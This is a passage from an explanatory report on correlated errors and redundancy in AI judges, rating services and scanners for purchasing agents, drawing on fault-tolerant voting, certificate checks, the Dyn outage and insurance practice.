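independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6.

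The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

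Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five weaker open ones raised the effective number of judges to 3.8, but this larger group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Adding weaker models can therefore make the verdict less accurate, even if their errors are different.

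A vote can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

### What fault-tolerant voting guarantees

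Some databases and blockchains use a stricter kind of voting called Byzantine fault tolerance. It keeps copies of a record consistent across several computers, called replicas, even if some of them fail in arbitrary ways, such as sending different answers to different users. Surviving *f* such faults generally takes 3*f* + 1 replicas, so four can survive one fault and seven can survive two.

A service with *n* replicas, of which up to *f* may be faulty, can't wait for all of them, because the faulty ones may never answer. It has to act once *n* − *f* have agreed. Any two groups of that size must share at least one honest replica. Otherwise one group could approve a supplier while the other withdraws the approval. Two such groups overlap in at least *n* − 2*f* replicas, and up to *f* of these may be faulty. So *n* − 2*f* has to be greater than *f*, which makes *n* at least 3*f* + 1. With only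 three replicas, one of them faulty, two groups of two might share only the faulty one, which could send each group a different answer.

A purchasing agent that only compares raters' signed verdicts for itself needs just 2*f* + 1 raters to tolerate *f* faulty ones. It can accept any verdict that *f* + 1 raters give, because at least one of them must be sound. This works only if all the sound raters reach the same verdict, which is more likely for a certificate check than for a judgement about a supplier's honesty.

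The guarantee no longer holds when a single cause affects more than *f* replicas. If seven replicas each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.003%. If all seven run the same software, and a bug has a 0.1% chance of breaking it that month, the bug is about 30 times as likely to make the system fail as separate faults are. Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the replicas agree, so they can all store the same false review.

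Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that this kind of voting suits AI agents poorly. An agent can return a fluent, well-formed and false answer without anyone intending to deceive. Agents with similar training data and prompts tend to give such answers on the same inputs, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. The title refers to an economic theory about used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ("lemons") pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Mittal expects the same in a market where any agent can advertise a skill at no cost. The paper offers a theoretical model and no new measurements, but the studies of language models support its claim about shared errors.

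Mittal suggests that buyers consult several attesters, outside bodies that test an agent and sign the result. Each buyer would compare the attesters' predictions with how its own purchases turned out, and give less weight to attesters that were too optimistic. This could expose an error that all the attesters share, because the buyer checks their predictions against deliveries rather than against each other. The method works slowly for a company that rarely buys, and a swindler can still profit in the meantime.

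### Four kinds of redundancy

A company might truthfully say that its agents use three trust services and still have very little protection. Redundancy can mean several servers, several operators, several sets of software and models, or several sources of evidence, and a system can have one without the next:

| What the system has several of | Example | What could still fail for all of them |
|---|---|---|
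| Servers | One rating company runs servers in three cities | The company's staff, passwords or scoring rules |
| Operators | Three companies run the same scanner | The scanner's code or language model |
| Software and models | Three companies use their own programs and different models to read one review ledger | The reviews on the ledger |
| Evidence | One company tests the supplier's endpoint, another checks its legal registration and a third places test orders | A cloud network that all three companies use |

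Amazon ran three copies of the same program in separate zones, but they failed to protect DynamoDB. Using several operators protects against bribery or bankruptcy at any one of them. But if they all use the same scanner, a skill that gets past it will get past all of them. Using different software would remove that weakness, but false reviews could still mislead every operator that reads the same ledger. Each could collect its own evidence instead, but that is harder and more expensive, which may be why raters prefer to share a ledger.

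The last row also shows that raters with separate evidence can still run on the same network. Most of the reachable MCP servers in Sohail's sample were on Cloudflare's network, and three careful raters could easily be there too.

Ghanem criticises the common practice of treating separate organisations as independent. A widely used engineering standard requires software checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same language model. Ghanem lists six things that two checkers may share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against.

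Changing vendors deals with only part of this list, since vendors often train on much of the same public text. A different method of checking may help more. For instance, a program that compares a file's fingerprint with an approved one doesn't share a language model's blind spots, though it will still accept the file if the approved version was malicious from the start.

### Checks from several places

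Certificate authorities use redundancy to guard against one cause of error, the diversion of internet traffic. In February 2022, thieves diverted traffic meant for a server of the South Korean company Kakao. A certificate authority checked who controlled the server's name, but the diversion sent its check to the thieves' server, so it issued them a genuine certificate for that name. They used the certificate to send altered code to users of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap and stole about $1.9 million.

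Such a diversion often affects only part of the internet, so a check from elsewhere may still reach the real server. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began checking from several networks in 2020. Industry rules now require all public authorities to do this, from locations at least 500 kilometres apart. Since September 2025, an authority has had to refuse a certificate if the results of too many remote checks differ from that of its main check. The minimum number of remote locations was two at first and rises to five on 15 December 2026. An authority that uses five or fewer may ignore one differing result.

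The checks protect against local diversions because they are run from different parts of the network. They share almost everything else, including the authority's software and the test they use. If a thief takes over the owner's DNS account, the checks from every location will confirm that the thief controls the name.

### Second suppliers after the Dyn attack

On 21 October 2016, attackers used hacked cameras and other devices to flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn ran DNS for many large websites, and Twitter, Netflix, Spotify and others were hard to reach for much of the day, although their own servers were working. A second DNS supplier could have kept them reachable, because a resolver that gets no reply from one supplier's servers tries the other supplier's.

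Researchers later found that some of Dyn's customers had added a second supplier, but that most large websites still relied on a single one. A group at Carnegie Mellon University compared the 100,000 most popular websites in 2016 and 2020. In 2020, 89% depended critically on an outside supplier for DNS, content delivery or certificate checks, and some of these dependencies had grown slightly since 2016.

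One reason may be that a site's owner who uses two suppliers has to pay both and keep their records identical, even when neither is failing. Some features, such as sending visitors to the nearest server, may also work differently at each. An owner who leaves Dyn for another company avoids much of this trouble but still has only one supplier. Companies will probably be just as reluctant to buy a second trust service for their agents, unless a failure has already cost them money.

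### What several answers cost

An agent that pays three raters instead of one sometimes gains very little accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, at about three times the cost.

Using several raters also takes longer if the agent waits for all of them. Suppose each of three raters takes more than two seconds on 5% of requests, independently of the others. An agent that waits for all three will wait more than two seconds 14% of the time. If it acts as soon as two agree, it will usually be much faster, because the second answer takes more than two seconds only when at least two raters are slow, which happens 0.7% of the time.

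Raters will often disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners' verdicts on 27,111 skills and found that a flag from one scanner was often a poor predictor of a flag from another. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examines similar disagreements between three scanners and the registry's own verdicts. Disagreement doesn't show that the scanners' errors are independent, because one scanner may simply flag more skills than another, and both may miss the same malicious one.

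The agent therefore needs a rule for conflicting answers. Suppose each of three independent raters wrongly approves 5% of bad providers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones:

| The agent accepts a provider if | Bad providers accepted | Honest providers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one rater approves | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| At least two approve | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three approve | 0.01% | 14.3% |

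A common cause of failure weakens the strictest rule most. If something misleads all three raters about the same 1% of bad providers, the share of bad providers accepted in the last row rises from about 0.01% to about 1%, roughly 80 times as high. The agent still rejects about one honest provider in seven.

For an irreversible payment, the agent can stop and ask a person whenever the services disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in Gothenburg that used two programs and turned red if their results differed. An Airbus control system also compared two programs, and disconnected when they disagreed so that a backup could take over. Neither system had to work out which program was right. But both programs could still make the same mistake, and the comparison would not detect it.

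The first row of the table also applies if the provider chooses which approval to show, as banks did with credit ratings. A buyer that fixes its own list of raters should still record a missing answer as missing. Otherwise a provider could avoid a strict rater by never applying to it.

### How to measure independence

An agent's owner can measure how often raters fail together by testing them on providers whose true quality is known. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this. Under the benchmark from Nogueira and colleagues, two raters that make *F*₁ and *F*₂ mistakes in the same *T* tests would be expected to share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* mistakes if they failed independently.

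Suppose two raters each miss 50 of 1,000 known swindlers. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 2.5 of the same swindlers. If they both miss 15, the overlap is six times what chance would predict, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.26. Three raters with this correlation between each pair are worth about two independent ones.

How independent raters appear depends on the test cases. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. Similarly, raters tested only on crude swindlers could look more independent than they would be against a skilled one. The raters should also give their verdicts without seeing one another's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce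 each other's errors and reach a false consensus. In *SLMJury*, models that debated before judging never did better than the strongest participant working alone.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable programs. If two raters each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they should both fail on about one case in a million. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher, a company would need about three million tests without a joint failure. No company has three million known swindlers to test, so companies also have to examine what the raters have in common.

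### What insurers ask

Insurers care a lot about shared dependencies because one cause could produce thousands of claims at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that insurers need to know how many agents depend on the same three model providers, the same two or three cloud companies, and the same tools and data sources. It says nobody tracks these figures systematically. It also calls for a map of how agents deal with one another, to show where a single failure would spread. Three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from better data of this kind.

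One proposal is for insurers to ask each company applying for cover about its agents' safeguards and how it governs their use. It also includes performance tests and, where suitable, chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see what else stops. Cutting off one rating service in such a test could reveal that its supposed backup depends on the same cloud account.

For now, insurers mostly limit their own exposure. Some policies exclude losses from a large outage at a model provider, so a company could be uninsured when such an outage disables all three of its raters. Payout limits are usually in the tens of millions of dollars. Like a buyer's spending cap, these limits contain the loss but don't make a joint failure less likely.

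Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from a different provider. This helps in an outage, but the backup may share the first model's errors. Backups can also make dependence harder to trace. If two raters use different models but have the same backup, they become less independent as soon as one switches to it. A buyer would need raters to disclose their backups as well as the models they normally use, and to report any change.
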